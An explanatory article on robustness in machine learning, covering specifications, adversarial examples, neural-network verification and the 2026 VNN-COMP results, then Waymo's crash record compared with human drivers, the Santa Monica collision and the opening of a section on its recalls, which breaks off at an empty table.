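# Robust machine learning in driving, weather forecasting and speech synthesis: benefits and barriers

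## What robustness and a specification are, and why meeting one should help

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. To build a program that recognises pedestrians, an engineer collects labelled pictures instead of writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. A training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Engineers call the result a model. Models now drive cars with nobody at the wheel, forecast the weather and read text aloud. They do well under ordinary conditions, and much of the argument about relying on them concerns unusual ones, such as fog, a heatwave more extreme than any on record, or a sentence that repeats one word four times.

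A specification is a stated relation that must hold between a system's inputs and its outputs or behaviour. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that the computer scientist Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the concrete example that an autonomous car never drives above the speed limit. It also gives an abstract example, "bad things do not happen", which no program can check until somebody defines the bad things. A system is robust if it continues to meet a specification on inputs that are unusual, degraded or chosen to cause failure. Calling a system robust therefore means little without naming the specification and the inputs. For example, a driving system could stay in its lane in any rain but still misread signs in a drizzle.

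Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in a model's training data and the conditions in which it is used, as when a car trained on dry roads is driven in snow. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Stickers on a road sign, for example, can make a car's camera system misread it. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) show a photograph of a three-toed sloth that an image classifier labels correctly with more than 99% confidence. They then change each pixel by at most 0.0078 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file and too small for people to notice. The same classifier labels the altered picture a race car, again with more than 99% confidence.

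Developers usually publish a model's average score on examples not used in training, and the sloth would hardly affect that average. Let f be the model, x an input, y the right answer, and L a loss that is 0 if the model is right and 1 if it is wrong. Let D be the set of changes that a robust model should tolerate, including no change.

- Average-case error is the mean of L(f(x), y) over the test examples.
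- Worst-case error is the mean, over the same examples, of the largest value that L(f(x + d), y) takes for any change d in D.

Suppose a model gets 990 of 1,000 test pictures right. Its average-case error is 1%. If, for 600 of those 990, some change in D makes the model's answer wrong, its worst-case error is 61%, which can't be inferred from the average-case error. Kohli and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind saw the same gap in software agents that navigate three-dimensional mazes. The agents matched people on average, but in certain mazes they almost always failed to find the goal, even after the researchers simplified the mazes by removing many of the walls.

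### Failures as bugs

Kohli and colleagues draw their general argument from ordinary software engineering. They define a bug as any behaviour that departs from the specification, so even a rare departure counts, however well the program otherwise performs. On this view, the sloth picture reveals a bug just as a crash does, and developers should look for such bugs before they release a model, as they would with any other program.

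Learned models are especially prone to bugs of this sort because their training examples specify the task only in part. Kohli explains this in an interview, *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). Programmers used to tell a computer how to do something. In supervised learning they show it what they want, one input and one output at a time, and leave the method to the training procedure. The examples fix the behaviour only at the points they cover. If the examples are that 1 should give 1 and 2 should give 4, then "square the number" and "triple it and subtract 2" both fit. For 3, the first rule gives 9 and the second gives 7, and the examples don't show which is right. A model with millions of internal numbers leaves far more room for such disagreement.

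Kohli adds that a short exam works for people because the examiner is also a person and can guess how the candidate would handle other questions. An examiner has no basis for such a guess about a neural network, the type of layered model used in most recent systems. A network may score very well on a standard image test and then label a slightly altered picture of a school bus an ostrich.

Finally, Kohli argues that safety work enables development, though he says many people regard it as a tax. He asks the listener to imagine driving around the planet. A driver without a seat belt will almost certainly complete the first kilometre, but a driver who wears one is far more likely to complete the whole circumference. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each kilometre carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending the trip. A one-kilometre drive then succeeds 99.999% of the time, and a 40,000-kilometre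 drive about 67% of the time. Cutting the risk per kilometre tenfold raises the long drive's success rate to about 96%. Kohli also points to Windows, whose crashes were once common and became rare after two or three decades of work on testing and verification.

The comparison with seat belts is persuasive about repeated use, because a failure too rare to notice in a demonstration is almost certain to occur across a fleet or a year of daily forecasts. It is weaker on drawbacks, because a seat belt barely burdens the driver, while robustness may reduce a model's ordinary accuracy. Not everyone accepts that reliability pays for itself, either. *Science of Safe AI*, which came out of a workshop, argues that companies give safety less priority because its value is hard to turn into money, and concludes that governments should fund the research. Many of the workshop's participants hold such grants,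 and Kohli likewise had an interest, since he was speaking about his employer's programme. Kohli himself accepts that the need for such care depends on context, and that an experiment or a proof of concept can go ahead without it. The argument gives a reason to expect robustness to benefit deployed systems, but it doesn't measure those benefits.

### Searching for failures and training against them

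Adversarial testing is a search for the input on which a model does worst. Projected gradient descent is a common method for image classifiers. The tester starts from a picture that the model labels correctly, calculates which small change to each pixel would raise the error fastest, takes a step in that direction and trims the result to stay inside D. The tester repeats these steps many times and from many starting points, since a search from a single point can miss failures.

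The strength of the search matters. According to Kohli and colleagues, many models that looked robust against weak attacks had essentially 0% accuracy against stronger ones. A developer who had run only the weak attacks would have released such a model with a false sense of security.

Kohli and colleagues also tested agents, which act over time and have no single input to alter. One of their methods changes the agent's surroundings to make its expected score as low as possible. The other trains a second model on earlier runs to predict which situations most often end in failure, then focuses testing on those. The team reports finding failures in minutes that random testing would have taken days to find or would have missed. Kohli compares the approach to an adaptive school exam, in which each question depends on the previous answer. With a car, the tester watches how it drives from A to B,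 forms an idea of the policy behind the driving and uses that to choose the next route.

A search for failures can find none even when some exist. Kohli and colleagues say that adversarial testing often leads people to overestimate how consistent a model is with its specification.

Robust training uses the same ideas to change the model. Ordinary training lowers the average-case error. Adversarial training first searches for the worst change in D to each example, then adjusts the model to give the correct output on the altered version. This search can also miss the worst change, so a model trained only against weak attacks may still fail against strong ones.

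For this reason several groups, including one at DeepMind, developed training methods that do not depend on any particular attack. These methods calculate an upper limit on how badly any change in D could violate the specification, and training then lowers that limit. The calculation has to be fast, because training repeats it constantly, and differentiable, which means it can show how a small adjustment to each of the model's internal numbers would move the limit. Interval bound propagation meets both conditions. Kohli and colleagues report that training with it lowered the provable error rate, the highest error rate that any attacker could cause, below the previous best on two standard image sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes).

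### Proving that no failure exists

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a specification holds for every input in a defined set. Kohli told Wiblin and Harris that even for a network that reads handwritten digits, all the computing power in the universe would not be enough to try the inputs one at a time. Verifiers instead describe the whole set at once by its boundaries. Kohli compares this to a room, which contains infinitely many points, all enclosed by the six planes of its walls, floor and ceiling. A verifier passes such an enclosure through the network layer by layer and checks whether everything inside the resulting enclosure meets the specification.

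A very small network is enough to show the method. It has two inputs, x1 = 1.0 and x2 = 0.5, and two hidden units:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with 0. The output is y = 2·h1 − h2, and the specification is that y is positive. At the stated inputs both hidden units equal 0.5, so y is 0.5, which meets the specification.

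Now suppose each input can vary by up to 0.05. Interval bound propagation replaces every number with a range and calculates the lowest and highest values at each step. The smallest possible x1 − x2 is 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.4, the largest is 1.05 − 0.45 = 0.6, and h2 has the same range. The method finds the lowest y by combining the smallest h1 with the largest h2, which gives 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2. The highest y is 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8. Every possible output lies between 0.2 and 0.8, which proves that y is positive for all these inputs.

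| | Inputs vary by 0.05 | Inputs vary by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| x2 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| h1 and h2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Calculated bounds on y | 0.2 to 0.8 | −0.1 to 1.1 |
| True range of y | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.9 |

With a variation of 0.1, the same steps give bounds of −0.1 to 1.1. The lower bound is negative, so the proof fails, even though the specification still holds. Both hidden units stay positive over the whole range, so ReLU changes nothing and y simplifies to x1 − 3·x2 + 1. The true minimum of y is 0.1, at x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0.6.

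The error comes from treating h1 and h2 as independent. The smallest h1 occurs only when x1 is 0.9 and the largest h2 only when x1 is 1.1, so they cannot occur together. In general, if each input varies by r, the calculated lower bound is 0.5 − 6r and the true one is 0.5 − 4r. The specification holds for any r below 0.125, but the interval method can prove it only for r below about 0.083.

Researchers call such a method sound but incomplete. Any specification it proves is true, but it cannot prove every true specification. A failed proof may mean that the network has a real fault or only that the bound is loose, and the user cannot tell which from the failure alone.

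Verifiers can tighten the bounds in several ways. One is to carry formulas in x1 and x2 forward instead of bare ranges, which in this case gives the exact answer. Kohli and colleagues trimmed the enclosure with cutting planes, which are extra constraints used in optimisation. Another method, branch and bound, splits the problem into smaller ones. With a variation of 0.1, cutting the range of x1 in half raises the lower bound in the worse half only to 0, and the proof needs a positive bound. Cutting each half again gives lower bounds of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 in the four pieces, so the proof succeeds with four small calculations instead of one. Given enough time, branch and bound can settle questions that a single pass leaves open. But the time needed can grow quickly, because each hidden unit that might be either positive or negative within the range can double the number of cases, and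 real networks have thousands of these units.

### What verifiers could handle in 2025 and 2026

Developers of verifiers compare their tools each year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. For each task, the tool receives a network, a specification and a time limit, and must either prove the specification or produce a counterexample, an input that violates it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams, 16 regular benchmarks and 9 additional ones. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 additional ones. These counts show that the field is growing, but not how much more powerful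 the tools became. One of the organisers' ideas for future rounds is to include benchmarks that track progress from year to year.

α,β-CROWN, whose team leaders work at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, won in 2026. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular tasks, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

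The 94% figure makes the state of the art look better than it is, because almost a third of the tasks involve sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The results of α,β-CROWN on seven of the benchmarks give a better idea of it.

| What the networks do | Parameters | Tasks | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
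| Classify sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Advise aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classify photographs (small vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognise traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classify photographs (100 classes) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classify photographs (200 classes) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
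| Classify photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Network size alone does not determine the outcome. VGG-16, a well-known image network, is by far the largest in the table, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its specifications, though some let only a single pixel change. The vision transformers are tiny, but transformers use more complicated arithmetic, which makes tight bounds harder to obtain. The benchmark's proposers had also removed the tasks that a simple method could prove, so the 77 undecided cases come from a deliberately difficult selection. Another tool, ACT, returned a proof for all 200 transformer tasks. This result calls for caution because the proposers had also removed most of the tasks with counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

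The traffic-sign networks are the closest of the seven to a job a car has to do, and the best of them is 96.45% accurate on German signs. In the competition, verifiers were useful on these networks only for finding faults. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 specifications, and no tool proved any of them.

For image classifiers, certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier also proves that no allowed change alters the label. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six networks for the 2026 competition with a recent robust-training method. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. On CIFAR-10, when each pixel could change by up to 2/255, the best certified accuracy was 66.04%, in a network with an ordinary accuracy of 83.54%. On TinyImageNet, which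 has 200 classes, the best certified accuracy at 1/255 was 28.35%, against an ordinary accuracy of 41.89%. So for about a third of the CIFAR-10 pictures, nobody can yet guarantee a correct label against changes as slight as those that turned the sloth into a race car.

A proof can also be wrong because the program that produced it has a bug. Ladner and colleagues counted 955 incorrect results from Agate, a new tool, 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, and one from the winner. Agate's developer attributed its incorrect results partly to a late programming error. The counts include counterexamples that failed the organisers' check, so many of them are not false proofs. Rounding can also make a proof wrong. Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, but a computer running the network rounds at every step, and in very close cases the results can differ. The organisers tightened their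 rules on rounding in 2026 but acknowledge that they have not removed the problem. In the longer term, they want tools to write out their proofs so that other software can check them.

### The cost in accuracy

Critics object that robust training can make a model worse at its ordinary task, and there is good evidence for this. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Pennsylvania, Robey (2024) trained image networks of two sizes on CIFAR-10, varying how much weight the training gave to robustness. As he increased that weight, both networks became more accurate under attack but less accurate on unaltered pictures.

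Kaulen's figures support this. The wider of his two CIFAR-10 designs had an ordinary accuracy of 85.37% when he trained it to withstand changes of 2/255, but 57.74% when he trained it to withstand changes of 8/255. A loss of almost 28 percentage points would rule out most practical uses. The loss comes from a demanding requirement, since the network has to give the same answer for every possible combination of changes, including combinations that no camera would produce.

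One reply is that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not fixed. Robey reports that a training method he developed improved on earlier methods in both, on CIFAR-10 and against changes of 8/255. The two findings are compatible because increasing robustness lowers accuracy within one method, but a better method can improve both. Robey also proposes a form of training that aims to balance average-case and worst-case performance.

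Part of the apparent trade-off between ordinary and certified accuracy may also come from the verifier, α,β-CROWN. At 2/255, Kaulen's wider network had a higher ordinary accuracy than the narrower one (85.37% against 83.54%) but a lower certified accuracy (60.28% against 66.04%). The verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of the pictures for the wider network and on 6.58% for the narrower one. This difference in unfinished proofs is larger than the difference in certified accuracy, so the wider network may turn out to be just as robust, or more so, once those proofs are finished.

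On balance, the objection is correct for image classifiers under today's methods, and developers should expect some tradeoff. How large a tradeoff they should accept depends on the use. All of this evidence comes from pixel-level changes to small photographs, so it doesn't measure the tradeoff for a weather model or a synthetic voice.

### Proofs cover only what somebody has written down

The other, more basic objection is that a verifier can prove only a specification that somebody has stated mathematically, and the things people care about most are often hard to state that way. No one has a formula for what a pedestrian looks like, for example. *Science of Safe AI* criticizes current research for usually limiting how much an attack on a vision system may change each pixel, when the disturbances that matter in practice come from rain, fog or physical alterations to the scene. A car's vision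 system can be proven robust to every change of up to 2/255 per pixel and still fail in a downpour, which changes most pixels by far more. The report adds that formal verification often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, and that it scales badly.

Researchers have tried to prove robustness to realistic changes by learning those changes from data. One competition benchmark joins two networks together. The first takes a picture of a handwritten digit and produces slanted versions of it, and the second has to recognise the digit in all of them. A verifier can then treat the degree of slant as an input that varies within a range. Six tools settled all 72 of these tasks in 2026, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. In principle, the same method could work with a network that adds rain to a street scene. The guarantee would cover only the rain that the network can generate, and someone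 would still have to show that real rain looks like the generated rain.

Engineers can also write the specification for the whole system rather than for one component. They may be unable to define a pedestrian, but they can state that the car must keep a minimum distance from any object in its path. They can then work out how early the camera system must detect an object, which is a useful requirement even though it doesn't describe what objects look like.

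Kohli and colleagues accept that correct behaviour is often difficult to state precisely. In 2019 they proposed, as future work, systems that start from a partial human specification and learn the rest from people's feedback. Learning the specification brings back some of the original difficulty, since the feedback is again a finite set of examples. A proof is still useful because it removes doubt about the statement it covers, but people have to judge by other means whether that statement captures what passengers, forecasters or listeners need.

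### A specification for driving, weather and speech

In driving, a specification could require the car to always have enough room to stop before reaching any object in its path. This would apply throughout the operational design domain, the set of roads, weather, speeds and times that the system's approval covers. The requirement is simple to write down but hard to check, because the car detects objects only through its sensors, and a failure to detect an object would also hide the violation.

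A conservation law can serve as a specification for a weather model, such as the requirement that the total mass of dry air in the forecast stay the same from one time step to the next. Anyone with the output can check this by adding up the mass of dry air over the whole globe, without waiting for the actual weather.

For text-to-speech, which produces spoken audio from written text, the specification could be that the audio contains every word of the text in order, with none repeated or added. A person can check one sentence by listening, but a developer checking a million sentences needs speech-recognition software, which also makes mistakes.

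## Waymo's crash record compared with human drivers

Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs taxis in American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. Its cars have driven far enough for researchers to compare their crash record with that of human drivers, and the comparison is the strongest evidence so far that automated driving benefits the public. According to Waymo's safety data page, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They drove 92.1 million of those miles in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta.

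A crash rate is an average over all the situations the cars encountered, so it resembles average-case error more than worst-case error. But an average over this many miles includes a lot of rare events, such as other drivers running red lights and pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars.

### How the comparison works

Comparing Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers requires the number of crashes and the miles driven for each. It is difficult to count the same kinds of crashes and miles for both.

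Waymo's crashes come from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, requires from every operator of automated cars. Operators must report any contact that allegedly caused damage, injury or death, however slight. Human crashes come from state databases of police reports, which omit many minor collisions. A comparison of all recorded crashes would therefore be unfair to Waymo, so its page concentrates on three outcomes that both kinds of record cover better:

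- any injury, to anyone inside or outside the Waymo car
- an airbag deployment in any vehicle in the crash
- a serious injury or worse, meaning that a police report lists an incapacitating injury or a death.

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, even when a speeding driver hits a Waymo car that is waiting at a light. It excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car and those in which its car was in a legal parking space, because police databases don't count such vehicles either.

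The comparison counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A fleet's record corresponds to the second figure, because its cars mostly collide with vehicles outside the fleet. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

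Waymo then corrects the human injury rate for under-reporting. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo divides the recorded rate by 0.68 to estimate the true one. Its human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles therefore implies a recorded rate of about 2.56. Without the correction, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo makes no correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably favours the human drivers.

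To compare similar roads, Waymo calculates the human crash rate from passenger-vehicle crashes and mileage in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It also weights that rate by where its own cars drive. Suppose, hypothetically, that people have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and drive the same distance in each, so their average is 4. If Waymo does three quarters of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 5. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

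### Results by severity

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's research team, covers 56.7 million miles and sorts crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo reported 96% fewer crashes with injuries. The rate of crashes with serious or worse injuries was 85% lower, a statistically significant result based on a small number of events.

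Waymo's page now covers nearly five times that mileage. The counts below are calculated from the figures it publishes, and the intervals from those counts, assuming that crashes occur independently at a constant rate (a Poisson distribution). The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's count but not for errors in the human benchmark.

| Outcome, to June 2026 | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
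|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63% to 92% |

Chance can't plausibly explain reductions of this size. The serious-injury figure is the least certain, partly because Waymo marks a crash's severity as unknown if it hasn't obtained the police report by the time it publishes. The previous edition of Waymo's page, which covered driving through March 2026, also implied three serious crashes, against about 50 expected. So the fleet drove another 50.7 million miles without adding to the count, which may reflect a quarter with unusually few serious crashes, missing police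 reports or both. Even two more serious crashes would lower the reduction only from 95% to 91%.

Results for single cities can be much weaker evidence. Waymo lists no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, a 100% reduction, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would have a 15% chance of recording none. In Los Angeles the expected number is about 10, so a count of zero there is much stronger evidence.

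### What the miles can show about deaths

Deaths are so rare that even this mileage provides little evidence about them. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate its safety in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Let r be that rate per mile and n the number of miles. If the fleet is exactly as dangerous as human drivers, it should expect rn deaths, and its chance of having none is e^(−rn). To claim with 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse, n has to be large enough to bring this chance down to 5%:

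- e^(−rn) = 0.05
- n = ln(20) / r = 2.996 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 test cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover this distance. Waymo's fleet would cover it in about 16 months at its spring 2026 pace. The fleet's total in June was 4 million miles short of the distance.

But 275 million miles is enough only if nobody has died. Waymo includes fatal crashes in its serious-injury category and doesn't list them separately. With one death, the same method would require about 435 million miles, with two about 578 million, and with three about 711 million.

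The national human rate is also a poor match because it covers every kind of American road, including rural highways, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets. Waymo advises against using a national average. If people driving on comparable streets caused deaths at half the national rate, the required distance would double to 550 million miles.

Passing this test would show only that a fleet is no worse than human drivers. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper on the statistics of fatal crashes, cites a RAND figure of 5 billion miles for showing a 20% improvement. Waymo would need about 25 years to drive that far at its recent pace. A much larger improvement could be shown sooner.

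Waymo agrees that it has too few miles for a statistical conclusion about deaths, so it offers a simulation instead. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the Waymo system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers cause, but it can't show whether automated cars would cause new kinds. The fall in serious injuries is probably better evidence that deaths have fallen too, since it comes from real traffic, though it is still indirect.

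### Objections to the comparison

One obvious objection to Waymo's analysis is that its own staff chose the outcomes and adjustments, and the company profits from a good result. Waymo replies that its methods have passed peer review and that anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, offers a more convincing reply. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They then compared those they judged reportable with the crashes that human drivers did report.

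The study covered about 50 million driverless miles and 64 police-reportable Waymo crashes. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Its overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The true gap may be wider, because the human data include only crashes that were reported, while the Waymo data include every crash that should have been. According to AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*, IIHS cautions that police never hear of roughly half of all crashes.

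The institute's study isn't fully independent of Waymo, however. Waymo supplied the mileage, and its page quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading of research partners. Operators also write the crash descriptions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint, used a language model to classify the same kind of descriptions from every operator. Of 512 crashes for which the operator's form named a police agency, the model classified 240 as not worth reporting to the police, and 237 of those descriptions didn't mention the police. A reader who relies on the descriptions alone could therefore miss many reportable crashes. Still, the two studies' similar results for injury crashes, 81% and 82%, are good evidence that Waymo didn't get its result by choosing a convenient method.

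Other critics object to the benchmark. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that being safer than human drivers is better than nothing but an unacceptable standard. The human average includes drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers, and many old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to know how its service changes the safety of today's roads, which is the usual question for a new vehicle technology. It adds that nobody has reliable figures for how many miles people drive sober and attentive.

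The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, produced better data on the effect of a car's age by comparing liability claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer cars explain little of the difference. The reply to Streetsblog is less convincing about driver attention, because the data can't be used to compare Waymo with a sober, attentive driver. That comparison matters to a careful person deciding whether to take a robotaxi, although a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis has good reason to compare them with the average driver.

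Waymo's restricted operating areas limit what can be concluded from the figures. The human benchmark comes from the same counties, so easy driving conditions in those cities can't alone explain the gap. But none of the five areas has much snow, and the figures exclude freeway miles because Waymo has driven too few of them. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, told ConsumerAffairs (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The evidence supports Waymo's safety within its present operational design domain, but not in conditions such as a Minneapolis blizzard.

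Waymo's injury figures are harder to compare with those of human drivers because a robotaxi on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside to hurt. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. In the comparison with human crashes, somebody was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when the car was carrying a passenger. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the gap in how often a crash caused injury. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The airbag point is persuasive because the reduction in airbag crashes was as large as the reduction in injury crashes. Empty cars may inflate the injury reduction somewhat, but they can't account for most of it.

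The remaining objection is that Waymo's cars have remote assistance, which lets a car request information from a person at another location when a situation is confusing. Waymo says that the car remains autonomous and that an outside audit found the programme in line with industry practice. The objection hardly matters for passengers and pedestrians, because the crash record already reflects any help the cars received, but it matters more for judging the software on its own.

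### The Santa Monica collision

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car with nobody in the driver's seat hit a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA's account, reported in Fox News' *Waymo under federal investigation after child struck*, the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV during morning drop-off and suffered minor injuries. Other children, a crossing guard on duty and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

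Waymo said the car detected the child as soon as the child began to emerge, and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact. It claimed that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicle Hits Child in California*, a report on the site CarComplaints. The difference would matter a great deal to the child, because a car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 miles per hour as at 6.

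Under steady braking, the distance a car needs to slow down is proportional to the decrease in the square of its speed.

- For Waymo's car, 17² − 6² = 253.
- For the imagined human driver, 17² − 14² = 93.

If both brake equally hard, the human brakes over only about 37% of the distance that Waymo's car does, because people react more slowly. That is plausible, but the comparison assumes that the human would have been driving at 17 miles per hour. A car that began braking where Waymo's did, but from any speed below about 15.9 miles per hour (the square root of 253), would have stopped before reaching the child. Even with the slower human reaction, a driver who had slowed to 9 miles per hour beside the double-parked cars would have stopped in time. Waymo may therefore be right about reactions, but whether its car should have been going more slowly remains an open question.

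NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed enough caution near a school, whether it obeyed the speed limit, how it responded to cues such as the crossing guard, and what it did after the crash. It opened this preliminary investigation within a week of the collision. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, opened its own case. By March 2026, The Verge Today (2026) could report only preliminary findings that the car was travelling at about 17 miles per hour when it braked and that it struck the child near the car's front-right headlight. Those findings don't settle whether the car had been careful enough.

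### How much of the benefit comes from robustness

The crash figures measure the whole service, and robustness is only one possible reason it is safe. Eric Teoh, who led the IIHS study, gave simpler reasons to Claims Journal in *Waymos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026): the cars don't get distracted or drunk and, as far as the institute knows, don't speed. A system with ordinary perception could avoid many crashes this way. Waymo had 2 single-vehicle crashes with injuries where 72 were expected, probably in large part because its cars drive sober and at legal speeds.

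The best evidence for robustness comes from intersections, which account for 389 (46%) of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo avoided relative to the benchmark. Waymo attributes the improvement there largely to detecting vehicles that run red lights and responding properly. A car running a red light is an unusual input in the sense used here because it breaks normal traffic rules, and a system that still avoids a collision is meeting its specification under difficult conditions. However, Waymo's explanation for the improvement is its own, and constant attention in every direction would also help there.

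Crash data also suggest that automated cars drive cautiously. Jang found that in same-direction sideswipes, the automated car was stationary at impact 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles. In the more severe rear-end crashes, automated cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind, whereas human drivers did each equally often. Waymo's smallest significant reduction in injury crashes, 48%, is in rear-end crashes. These account for 88 of its 183 remaining injury crashes, and a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

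Sensor redundancy is harder to separate from robustness because it is one way to make a system robust. Waymo's cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. If glare blinds a camera, the other sensors can still detect the car ahead. The driving system is then robust to glare even if the model that interprets the camera images is not. Remote assistance has a similar effect, since a person may help in the unusual situations where the software is least reliable.

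To measure how much robust models contribute to safety, researchers would need crash rates for the same cars with more and less robust software, or for human and automated driving under the same unusual conditions. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group, and public data on human mileage are not detailed enough for the second comparison. The crash record is therefore strong evidence for the safety of the whole system, but only suggestive evidence for the contribution of robustness. It also excludes violations that end without a collision, so a very low injury rate is compatible with the failures around school buses, flooded roads and closed lanes that led Waymo to recall its software.

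## Waymo's recalls over school buses, flooded roads and closed lanes

Waymo's injury rate is far below that of human drivers, but many traffic rules forbid behaviour that usually ends without an injury. For example, a driver who passes a stopped school bus will probably hit nobody, but the law forbids it because a child may be crossing out of the driver's sight. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed five recalls with NHTSA over failures to follow such rules, each involving a simple rule that a learner driver would know.

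In American law, a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains that a manufacturer has to file one even if it has already repaired the fault. Waymo owns its cars and updates them wirelessly, so a recall rarely takes one off the road. Its earlier recalls followed collisions. Two in 2024 concerned crashes into a towed pickup truck and a telephone pole, and one in May 2025 concerned at least seven low-speed crashes into chains, gates and similar barriers. Most of the incidents behind the five later recalls involved no collision.

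| Filed | Rule | Known incidents | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
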